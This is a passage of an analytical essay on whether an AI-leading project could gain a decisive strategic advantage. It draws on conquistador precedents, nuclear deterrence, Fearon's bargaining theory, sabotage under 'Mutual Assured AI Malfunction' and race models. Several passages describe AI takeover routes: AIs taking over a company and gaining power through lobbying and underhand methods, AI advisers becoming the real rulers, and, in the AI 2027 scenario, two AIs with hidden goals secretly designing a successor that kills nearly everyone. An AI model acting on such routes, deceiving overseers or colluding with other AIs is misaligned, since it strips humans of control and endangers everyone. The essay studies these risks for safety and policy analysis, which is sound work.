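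One reader suggested that the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas after all, and Kokotajlo thought this possible. Even then, the original argument would still fail, because the leader in the example needs 3,000 secrets however one measures the lead.

Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose forecast Kokotajlo had started from, had raised a different objection. He argued that a project that hoards its inventions earns nothing from them, while its competitors sell theirs, buy more equipment and gain access to one another's work. This is close to Hanson's argument about trade. Kokotajlo answered that investors might support a secretive project for several years, or that a government might tax the whole economy to pay for one. A government-funded project seems much more plausible, since its funds would grow with the economy.

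Christiano did accept that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that faster progress would shorten the time this took. His doubts were about companies. Kokotajlo replied in the review that a company wouldn't have to fight the American government, because it could use AI to gain control through more effective lobbying, activism and some underhand methods. He usually imagines that AIs would already have taken over the company. He still thinks a decisive advantage is likely if one company does about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He doesn't explain how he arrived at that figure, and the condition is much harder to meet than a lead of a few months.

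### The conquistadors as a precedent

A small group can take over a larger one without starting out stronger than the rest of the world combined. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo looks to three European commanders of the early sixteenth century for historical examples.

| Commander | European force | What he took | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–21 | about 500 on landing, about 1,000 at the end | Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, with over 200,000 people | smallpox, and widespread resentment of Aztec rule |
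| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 on arrival | the Inca emperor and later his capital; Spanish control was complete only in 1572 | an epidemic and a civil war |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–13 | usually about 1,000 | strategic ports around the Indian Ocean | local conflicts, but no epidemic or civil war |

The invaders' technology was better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so. Spanish guns took about two minutes to reload, and many of Cortés's men exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Some of Afonso's enemies had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo suspects that the rest of the invaders' advantage was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had acquired in earlier conquests. They knew how to find allies and when they could get away with breaking a promise.

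*Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a later talk, describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. By the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, and Spaniards made up only about 1% of his army.

Historians also give local allies much of the credit. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, rejects the idea that a few Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. According to *Myths of military revolution*, Europeans expanded before the Industrial Revolution by winning local support and, above all, by deferring to powerful non-European states, while new military methods hardly mattered. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008) give technology a larger role, at least at sea, and consider heavy guns on sailing ships critical to European victories outside the Americas. Such guns help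 to explain Afonso's success. Both accounts could be partly right, since armed ships could capture ports without threatening the large empires inland.

The role of disease is harder to settle. According to PBS's *How smallpox devastated the Aztecs*, an epidemic reduced the population of Tenochtitlan by 40% in 1520, and Cortés could not have taken the city without it. Matthew Barnett similarly objected to Kokotajlo that disease explained the American conquests much better than technology or strategy did. Kokotajlo replied that even if 90% of a population died, the invaders would still have been outnumbered by about 1,000 to one instead of 10,000 to one. Barnett thought this missed the point, because a society that has lost so many people may no longer have a working chain of command.

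Figures as high as 90% describe the combined deaths from several epidemics over a much longer period. For the 1520 epidemic in Mexico, the historian McCaa (1995), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, favours a death toll of less than half the population, but far higher than smallpox caused in Europe at the time. His evidence supports Barnett's point about leadership. The ruler Cuitlahuac, who had driven the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan, died of smallpox after a reign of eighty days. Smallpox killed many other native leaders too, and Cortés chose some of their successors. But it also killed allies of Cortés, including the Tlaxcalan lord who had persuaded his people to stay loyal to the Spaniards after their defeat.

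Cortés had already won over the Tlaxcalans and taken the Aztec emperor hostage when smallpox reached the mainland in the spring of 1520, carried by a force sent to arrest Cortés. The Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, on 30 June, a few months before the epidemic arrived there, and he captured the city only after it had struck. Skill and alliances had therefore gained him a great deal without help from disease, but they had not been enough to hold the city. He also returned with a much larger army of allies, so the order of events does not show how much of his final victory was due to smallpox.

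Kokotajlo concludes that an AI takeover might need neither miraculous technology nor a war between humans and robots. People with AI advisers could defeat other people, and the advisers might end up as the real rulers, using the humans who obeyed them to put down those who did not. The precedents make it easier to see how a party with few resources of its own could become powerful, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone could gain power over every rival. The conquistadors beat particular states in particular regions, while Europeans elsewhere were deferring to stronger states.

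### Nuclear forces that survive a first blow

The Aztecs and Incas could not destroy Spain in return, but nine states now have nuclear weapons. The larger nuclear powers have spread theirs among submarines, mobile launchers and hardened silos so that some would survive a surprise attack. A leader that wanted to disable such a rival would have to destroy nearly all of these weapons or intercept any that were launched.

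A leader with a very good chance of destroying each of a rival's weapons may still fail to destroy them all. Suppose a rival has ten missile submarines at sea and the leader has a 95% chance of sinking each one. If the chances are independent, there is a 40% probability that at least one survives, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. Raising the chance of sinking each submarine to 99% lowers that probability to about 10%. Missile defence has the same difficulty. If 200 warheads survive the first attack and the defences stop 99% of them, two would get through on average.

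But the chances might not be independent. A new kind of sensor could reveal every submarine at once, or a single fault could make the whole attack fail. The leader would have trouble finding out which was more likely, because it could not rehearse the attack against the real targets.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks the advantage from superintelligence would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. He suggests that better sensors and targeting could transform missile defence, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. This seems physically possible, but construction on that scale would be hard to hide, and a rival could respond by building more missiles or finding other ways to deliver its warheads. His conclusion therefore depends on the leader finishing its defences before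 anyone else can adapt.

A government might also regard the loss of two cities as unacceptable, while an AI with copies in many places might not. The threat to an AI would depend mainly on whether the surviving warheads could destroy the power stations and factories it relied on.

### Industry, supplies and time

Destroying a rival's weapons would not stop it from making new ones. Factories, data centres and skilled people are scattered over whole countries. As Wu points out, a leader also cannot disable a competitor it does not know about. To prevent rivals from rearming, the leader would have to occupy them, watch them closely or destroy much of what they had. Occupation can fail even with far better equipment. The United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001 with weapons decades ahead of the Taliban's, and the Taliban retook the country in 2021.

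The leader would also have to keep its own machines supplied. To illustrate the value of a thirty-year lead, Kokotajlo imagined the Germany of 1939 appearing in the world of 1910, where he thought it could defeat everyone. A reader objected that its tanks would soon run out of fuel, because Europe in 1910 could not produce enough of the fuel and steel they needed. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would conquer western Europe first and use the industry there, though he admitted he might be wrong. An AI power that depended on foreign chip-making equipment would face a similar problem and might have to capture its suppliers without damaging them.

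More intelligence also cannot always speed up physical work. Takahashi points out that an AI can make large improvements to its hardware only by testing new ideas in the physical world, where every process has its own pace. Simulations would not always help, since a computer usually needs longer than real time to model an unfamiliar material in enough detail to discover something new about it. Distance adds another delay, because a signal travelling at the speed of light takes about 67 milliseconds to get halfway round the Earth. An AI spread over the planet would have to wait for its distant parts or let them act separately. That would hardly matter in a conflict with humans, but it might in a conflict with other fast AIs.

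A discovery can take years to become a weapon. Wu notes that German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and that the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945, even though the United States had made it a wartime priority. Rivals can use such a delay to prepare, and they need only enough technology to block the leader, which is usually easier to get than the means to dominate everyone. AI-run laboratories and factories could greatly shorten the delay, but the leader would gain nothing if its rivals' preparations sped up equally.

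### Cyber attack as a shortcut

Takahashi describes two ways an AI might gain a decisive advantage. It could repeatedly upgrade its own hardware, or it could take control of most of the world's computing power. The second looks quicker because the computers already exist. Some supporters of what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls the dominance doctrine expect that cyber attacks could completely disable a rival's ability to retaliate. A leader that could both seize computing power and disable retaliation this way would avoid much of the slow work of building factories and weapons.

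Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, provide some evidence about the early part of this route. In the institute's 2026 cyber evaluations, AI systems completed some multi-step attacks in simulated networks with little or no human help. Automated intrusion is therefore no longer just hypothetical, and an AI capable of it would need fewer human accomplices.

Disabling a nuclear power would be much harder than breaking into a simulated network. The leader would have to get into many different military systems, some of them cut off from public networks, and keep its access secret until it could disable them all at nearly the same time. It would then have to prevent repairs. A submarine crew might still be able to launch its missiles after losing contact with headquarters, depending on the orders and safeguards its government had already chosen.

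The evaluations also test a system against a fixed set of targets, whereas a decisive advantage depends on how far the attacker's capabilities exceed the defender's. If rivals have AIs of similar quality to find and fix their own weaknesses, scores could rise quickly without bringing anyone closer to domination. The danger would be greater if one side kept a much better system to itself, or if defenders took months to install fixes that their AIs had found in minutes.

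## Why a leader or a laggard might attack, and why they might bargain

A power strong enough to defeat its rivals may still prefer not to fight them, because war destroys things that even the winner values. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rivals who know this don't agree on a division that reflects the likely result of a war, and so avoid fighting it.

Suppose a leader and a laggard both want something worth 1 in total, such as a region or control of a technology. If they fight, the leader has a 0.7 chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 0.1 from the war, whoever wins. The leader can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting, and the laggard 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The total is only 0.8 because the war destroys the rest. Both sides would therefore do better with a deal that gives the leader between 0.6 and 0.8 and the laggard the remainder. In general, if p is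 the leader's chance of winning and c₁ and c₂ are the leader's and the laggard's losses from war, both sides do better with any deal that gives the leader between p − c₁ and p + c₂.

A deal in this range can still be terrible for the laggard. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage might have a 99% chance of winning a war and lose the equivalent of only 0.1% of the prize by fighting it, in which case the laggard could get at most about 1% of the prize in a deal. The laggard might have to disarm or accept annexation, so bargaining can end its independence without a war, although its people would probably survive.

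The costs in the model are relative to the prize, so a bigger prize narrows the range. A war that cost each side $2 trillion would cost a tenth of a $20 trillion prize but only a hundredth of a $200 trillion one. With the same 0.7 chance of winning, the range would shrink from 0.6–0.8 to 0.69–0.71. Both sides would still prefer some deals to war, but a small misjudgement could make them miss every one.

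Bostrom expected an AI that valued resources in proportion to their quantity to take gambles that a government would refuse. In Fearon's model, a willingness to take such gambles is not enough to cause a war. The figures above assume that both sides value the prize in proportion to its size, and more cautious rivals would have an even wider range of deals. Only a side that enjoyed gambling for its own sake might prefer to fight. Fearon compares a ruler of this kind to a compulsive gambler and suggests Hitler as a possible example.

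Rivals may still fail to find a deal because they disagree about who would win. If the leader puts its own chance of winning at 0.7 and the laggard puts its own at 0.6, the leader will insist on at least 0.6 and the laggard on at least 0.5, which together exceed what there is to share. They could compare evidence, but each has reasons to bluff and keep secrets. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Japan knew far more than Russia about the quality of the Japanese army. Fearon notes that the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and that explaining the war plan would have made the plan less likely to work. Similarly, a government that proved its cyber weapons could break into a rival's networks would be showing the rival what to repair.

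Better information doesn't always bring peace. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler's aims and became confident that it faced an enemy it would rather fight than satisfy.

### Promises that a stronger side would break

A deal can also fail when both sides agree on all the facts. In a commitment problem, a deal would benefit both sides, but one side cannot trust the other to keep it once the other is stronger.

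Suppose the laggard would have a 0.4 chance of winning a war today but only a 0.05 chance once the leader has pulled ahead. Each side still loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins, so a war now would leave the laggard with an expected 0.3 and the leader with 0.5. Both would prefer a lasting peace that gave the laggard 0.4 and the leader 0.6. But once the leader is ahead, it can expect 0.85 from a war and has no reason to accept less. The laggard would get at most 0.15, and possibly nothing, because by then it would lose more by fighting than it could expect to win. If only the division after the leader's rise counts, the laggard does better by attacking now.

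As Fearon explains, the laggard attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't believe the leader is planning an invasion. German leaders had a similar worry in 1914 about Russia's growing military power. Russia could have promised restraint in the Balkans, but nothing would have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this worry caused the First World War by itself, but he thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk war.

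A leader could try to pay for peace in advance by giving the laggard nearly everything until the balance of power shifts. Fearon's model shows when this would fail. He divides the future into periods and gives each a weight of δ, a number between 0 and 1, relative to the period before. The leader's chance of winning is p₁ in the first period and p₂ from then on, and c is the laggard's cost of war, measured in periods of full control. The laggard will attack, even if it can have everything in the first period, when

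δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

With p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.95 and c = 0.1, the outcome depends on δ. If δ is 0.6, the first period is worth 40% of the future, and the leader can prevent an attack by conceding it to the laggard. If δ is 0.9, the first period is worth 10% and the laggard attacks. The speed of the shift therefore matters as well as its size. A leader whose advantage took decades to build could make concessions for many years, but one whose AI became decisive within months would have very little time to make them. Powell traces several kinds of war to shifts in power that are both large and rapid.

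The leader could instead give away some of the sources of its strength. European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, a practice known as compensation. A leader in AI might do something similar by sharing chips or access to its models, or by slowing down. Bargaining is also easier if the sides can make concessions in small pieces. Fearon finds that bargaining over strategic territory breaks down only when even the smallest possible transfer would cause a large jump in one side's chances of winning.

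If a lead is self-reinforcing, the laggard has a reason to attack soon, because its prospects are getting worse. If diffusion is about to erode the lead, the leader has that reason instead. For example, a leader that would win a war with a probability of 0.9 today but 0.5 in a few years can expect a payoff of 0.8 from fighting now, but at most 0.6 from a deal made later.

Powell adds that a power might attack just to stop paying for defence. If deterring its rival meant keeping up an arms race forever, one war to remove the threat could look cheaper. Staying in a race between rapidly improving AIs could be very expensive, so this motive might affect both leaders and laggards.

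An advantage to whoever strikes first creates another commitment problem. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a shoot-out but would most like to shoot the other in the back. People can often sustain a bargain by punishing whoever breaks it, but a gunslinger who has been killed can't do that. Suppose the leader wins with a probability of 0.8 if it attacks first and 0.55 if the laggard does, and each side loses 0.1 of the stakes by fighting. The leader will hold back only if it gets at least 0.7 of the stakes, and the laggard only if it gets at least 0.35. These shares add up to more than 1, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often been enough to cause a war, because even in July 1914 governments did not reason this way. He thinks it more often makes other disputes harder to settle. Cyber weapons might create a larger advantage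 on Earth, and some writers expect an overwhelming one between civilisations in space.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the leader from 1945 to 1949, with the world's only atomic bombs, but many of its officers expected the Soviet Union to build some before long. Its own stockpile was small for most of this time. The Department of Energy's (1993) figures are lower than those in NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, an unofficial count by an American environmental group, but both rise steeply only towards the end of the period.

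| Year | Department of Energy | NRDC |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

Senior people proposed attacking first. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) reports that Admiral Ralph Ofstie argued in a classified memo for a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons. In 1947, a board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini concluded that offensive measures were generally the only effective defence against atomic attack. It wanted the United States to be ready to use them before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the President should consider this change of strategy and marked the relevant paragraphs for him.

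*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper on AI and national security, also counts the philosopher Bertrand Russell among those who proposed preventive nuclear strikes. Perkins (1994) gives a more qualified account, in which Russell hoped the United States could use the threat of war to make the Soviet Union accept world government or international control of atomic energy. He was recommending an ultimatum that might have led to war, but the best result would have been for the Soviet Union to give way.

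Some of the most prominent public calls for preventive war came after the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949. A year later the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Shortly afterwards General Orvil Anderson, commandant of the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview. The Air Force relieved him of his post, and Time's *Background For War* reported that President Truman had effectively muffled official discussion of the subject.

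The United States also offered a bargain. In 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should control all dangerous atomic work, starting with uranium mines. Cheating would have been easier to recognise than under an ordinary ban on bombs, because opening a mine without permission would have been a violation whatever the uranium was for. But the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, and the Soviet Union would have no veto over punishments. Soviet negotiators wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. This was a commitment problem, because each government wanted the other to weaken itself and then rely on a promise. Hostility and the Soviet bomb project would have made agreement difficult even without it.

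The simplest explanation for why the Americans never attacked is that they could not have won without heavy losses. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* notes that the early plan Pincher depended on forward air bases that were not available at the time. Military studies also predicted that the Soviet army would overrun large parts of Western Europe. In 1949 the Harmon Report estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry without appreciably weakening the population's will to fight, and might even strengthen it. In terms of Fearon's model, the leader's chance of winning was well below 1 and its losses from fighting would have been high. American allies would also have suffered much of the damage.

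Political and moral restraint may have mattered too. Gentile thinks an American ideal of never striking the first blow helped keep preventive war from becoming official policy. Truman wrote in his memoirs that the only thing war prevents is peace. However, Gentile warns that Truman projected later ideas about deterrence onto these years, when the military's plans were mostly about winning a war. The memoirs are therefore better evidence of Truman's opinion of preventive war than of his government's strategy.

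The American government may also have seen the window as less urgent than it looks in hindsight. American intelligence expected the first Soviet bomb several years later than it came, and planners thought the Soviet Union would avoid a major war for some time. If the government therefore expected its advantage to decline slowly rather than suddenly, Fearon's model would predict less pressure to attack.

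These explanations are compatible, and we can't tell from this case which mattered most. The United States had few bombs for most of its monopoly, so nobody knows whether moral restraint would have held if it could have disarmed the Soviet Union quickly and at little risk. A leader with a superintelligence might be in that position. The case does show that a leader won't always attack before it loses its advantage, even when senior officers have pointed out to the President that the advantage is temporary.

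### Sabotage between AI powers

If a lead in AI tends to grow, the laggard has the stronger reason to act early. Some supporters of an American lead expect a well-timed offer to prevent this. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who would offer China a deal once it became clear that the United States would win decisively. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules on safety and the spread of the technology. He expects China to agree because it would have no alternative.

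The commitment problem is a serious difficulty for this plan, because the United States would be promising non-interference when it could already interfere whenever it liked. China would also have its best chance of stopping the American project before the offer arrived. Aschenbrenner wants to avoid last-ditch attempts at sabotage, but delaying the offer until American victory was certain might provoke such attempts if China saw the deal coming and didn't trust it.

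Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if a state sought sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project before it was finished, because it would threaten them whether it succeeded or failed. If the state kept control of the AI, it could dominate them, and if it lost control, the AI could destroy everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and they think it already exists.

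They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. Intelligence agencies spy on the project.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training data, the model or the chips.
3. Open cyberattacks shut down a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy data centres or their power stations.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

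Protecting a project against all of this would be hard. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring total spending to several hundred billion dollars. It would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

In the bargaining model, sabotage is a less destructive form of preventive war. A laggard that can halt the leader's rise with a cyberattack doesn't have to fight a full war, so its threat to act is easier to believe. A leader that believes the threat may decide not to pursue that rise. It might also accept inspections, to show that it is not doing anything worth sabotaging. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on what would provoke each response and building large data centres far from cities. They see the standoff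 as a temporary period in which states could develop ways to verify what others are doing and then build more capable AI safely.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence of this kind could prevent an AI race and its harms, since both sides would slow down. But the comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect, because nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack that everyone will notice, whereas sabotage has to happen before a project succeeds. The laggard must therefore know that the project exists, judge how close it is to success and find a way to stop it in time.

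Satellite images can show large data centres but not what programs they are running. Suppose a country has 20 large data centres and is using one of them to build a superintelligence. A rival has a test with a 90% chance of flagging that one and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each of the others. On average, the test would produce 0.9 correct flags and 1.9 false ones, so only about a third of the flags would be correct. Inspections could improve these odds. But their findings might also bring an attack forward, much as Britain became readier to fight when it understood Hitler better. A laggard that learned it had six months left would have more reason to strike than one that thought it had six years.

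Secret sabotage also does little to deter anyone who doesn't notice it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable and often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so sabotage can pass for an accident. A leader that blamed a failed run on a software fault would try again. For deterrence to work, the leader must at least suspect its rival, which removes much of the benefit of secrecy.

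It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. AI usually improves through many small steps, with nothing as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion, so a leader might get most of the way to superintelligence without taking any one step that seemed worth a confrontation. Hendrycks and colleagues count setting thresholds and watching rival projects among the open-ended problems that have no final technical solution. They also say a state should expect sabotage if any rival considers its project too dangerous. In practice, the most nervous government with the means to act would then set the threshold.

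The main concern in *Against racing to AGI* is escalation. If leading projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes, and the article argues that this would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues think such strikes would probably be unnecessary. But strikes could become the only option left if the leader's AIs kept rivals out of its computers.

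A missile strike on a nuclear power would also be far more dangerous for the laggard than a cyberattack. In the earlier example, the laggard had a 0.4 chance of winning and could expect 0.3 from fighting, after a loss of 0.1 from the fight itself. If the risk of nuclear retaliation raised that loss to 0.3, it could expect only 0.1, less than the most it might get by waiting. The leader might then doubt that the laggard would strike, though a sufficiently frightened government might still do so. MAIM therefore looks most plausible while the laggard can carry out sabotage without losing much and AI development depends on a few huge, vulnerable sites. It would be much less reliable against a project that was well defended or spread over many places.

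### Bargains between AIs

Rival AIs might find it easier than governments to make a deal. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, has two endings. In the race ending, the United States and China each come to depend on a superintelligent AI that secretly has its own goals. The American system aims to do research and accumulate knowledge, while the Chinese one aims to survive and expand. Both countries are building up their armed forces, and people fear a war.

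The AIs then propose a peace treaty. Both countries will replace their systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve both nations. Factories will gradually replace existing chips with new ones that resist any attempt to run a different AI. Human leaders see the treaty as an end to the arms race, but the two AIs have designed Consensus-1 to serve their own goals, and it later kills nearly everyone.

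The AIs bargain for the reason given in Fearon's model. Each would prefer to control everything, but would rather have half for certain than an even chance of all or nothing. Even the kind of AI that Bostrom expected to gamble would prefer the deal, because it would lose something by fighting. The joint successor, Consensus-1, then solves the commitment problem, because once it is running everywhere, neither of the original AIs can break the agreement. Replacing the chips gradually also helps, because no single step gives either side a sudden advantage.

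Peace between the most powerful actors doesn't guarantee that the human line continues, because nothing in the model requires their bargain to spare third parties. Russia, Prussia and Austria kept the peace among themselves in 1772 partly by each taking a piece of Poland, and by 1795 the Polish state no longer existed. Two AIs could likewise avoid a destructive war by dividing resources that belonged to people, unless humans could still do them serious damage or had something worth trading.

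The scenario is fictional, so it cannot show that such a deal would be possible. The deal depends on the AIs being able to verify promises better than states can, which there is some reason to expect. A government cannot inspect a foreign leader's mind or know how that leader would behave in ten years, and the leader may have lost office by then. But an AI could give its rival a complete copy of itself. The rival could study the copy and test it in thousands of simulated situations where the copy would benefit from breaking the agreement.

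Simple programs can already make promises of this sort. Suppose two programs must each decide once whether to keep or break a deal, and each can read the other's code. A program could follow the rule "keep the deal only if the other program is identical to me". Two identical programs with this rule would both keep the deal. If someone altered one of them to cheat, the other would detect the difference and break the deal. Gunslingers cannot do this, because neither can inspect the other's intentions before turning his back.

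Modern AI systems are much harder to interpret than these programs. Their behaviour comes from billions of numerical values set during training, and nobody can yet reliably work out a system's goals from them. A superintelligence might learn to do this for today's systems, but would still have to do it for a rival as complex as itself. The rival might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Handing over a complete copy of a system would reveal its weaknesses and most of its technology. Japan had the same difficulty in 1904, when it could not prove its strength without giving away its plans.

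An inspector that both sides trusted could remove part of this danger. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine a project's code and report only whether it was obeying the rules. A human inspector might remember or leak what they saw, whereas the parties could design an AI not to. But somebody would have to check the inspector, and even a perfect inspection of one system would not reveal a hidden copy in another data centre. AIs would therefore still have to search buildings and count chips, as states do.

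Whether two AIs can reach a deal may depend more on their relative strength than on the fact that they are machines. Two equally capable systems might be able to check each other's work, including the design of a joint successor. If one were far ahead, it might be able to hide a flaw that the other could not find. The weaker AI would then have little reason to trust the deal, and like a weaker state, it might prefer to attack while it still could. AIs might therefore bargain well in a close race but find it much harder when one was about to win everything.

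Humans would be the weaker party in almost any of these negotiations. In *AI 2027*, experts from both countries work on the treaty but depend on the AIs to tell them whether its terms are safe. AI inspections could fail in the same way if governments relied on inspectors whose goals they couldn't check.

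## How a race for the whole prize can leave no human winner

A race can end in disaster for everyone in it even if the prize is much smaller than the racers think. A company or state that expects the first superintelligence to decide who rules the world has a reason to skip safety work that would slow it down. If that work was necessary, the result may be an AI that nobody controls, whether or not a human winner could have dominated the rest. President Trump expressed this belief in September 2026, when a reporter asked him whether the AI industry should slow down. He replied that America was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Common Dreams.

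### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned this worry into a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

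A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival builds a working AI, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, because the team gets s on average from its own AI and s(1 − e) from a rival's. But the team might have won anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely for nothing, at an average cost of ε/n. Teams go on cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

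s = µ / (en)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no team could do better by changing its choice alone.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5. The chance of disaster is 50%, and each team has a 25% chance of ending up with a working AI. If both had taken full precautions, each would have had a 50% chance. Both teams cut safety equally, so neither gains an advantage over the other.

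The teams act on the enmity they feel, whether or not it is justified. If each wrongly believed that the other's success would ruin it, the chance of disaster would still be 50%, whereas at an enmity of 0.5 both would have chosen complete safety.

More teams make the race more dangerous in most cases, and so does information about capabilities. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

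| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Information is harmful because it shows teams when they are in a close race. Suppose everyone knows the leader is 0.3 ahead of the next team, with enmity at 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could drop to just under 0.2 and win, with nearly a 20% chance of a working AI. The runner-up would prefer that to losing, so the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.3, where the runner-up could pass it only by abandoning all precautions. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

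The danger falls as µ rises, because cutting corners then makes less difference to who wins. When µ is high and teams know only their own capabilities, adding teams can even reduce the danger, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster and that the teams cannot negotiate. It also leaves out what happens after the first AI works. If followers would soon catch up, losing the race would matter less and enmity ought to be lower.

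### The race experiment

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a similar race online. Each player ran a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one.

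The player ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, or 50 in a tie. But the winner could then suffer a setback and lose all earnings. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The payoffs made a little corner-cutting very attractive, even with the 90% maximum. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would each finish with 59 units. If one chose Unsafe once, that player would win outright, with a 10% chance of a setback, and could expect about 99 units. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect only about 7 units.

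Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 338 players.

In that analysis, players responded most clearly to their rival's last choice. When a player had just chosen Safe and the race was level, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence that players responded to falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

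Every player in the experiment had a rival, so the results can't show how much of the Unsafe development was due to competition. A setback ruined only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would also harm people who had been careful. Real racers might therefore be more cautious, or they might feel that their own caution was pointless.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a game of trust

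Supporters of racing often describe the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, argues that AI development has this structure. It also argues that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons were, because civilian and military AI are difficult to separate, entry is cheaper, and economic and military motives both favour speed. If this is right, promises to slow down are worth little unless someone can enforce them.

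Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumption behind racing, that a superintelligence could defeat the armed forces of a great power, is also a reason not to race. An AI that strong would threaten the state that built it if the state lost control. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the AI might be able to overthrow their own government. Rivals would also have a reason to attack the project before it was finished. A state that understood this would prefer to hold back as long as its rivals did, and would race only if it expected them to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma.

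The type of game depends on how much a side would gain by racing alone. In an example where each side gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races, suppose racing alone is worth 2. A side should then hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will too. If racing alone is worth 9, the threshold rises to 50%. If it is worth 12, a side should race however much it trusts the other, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

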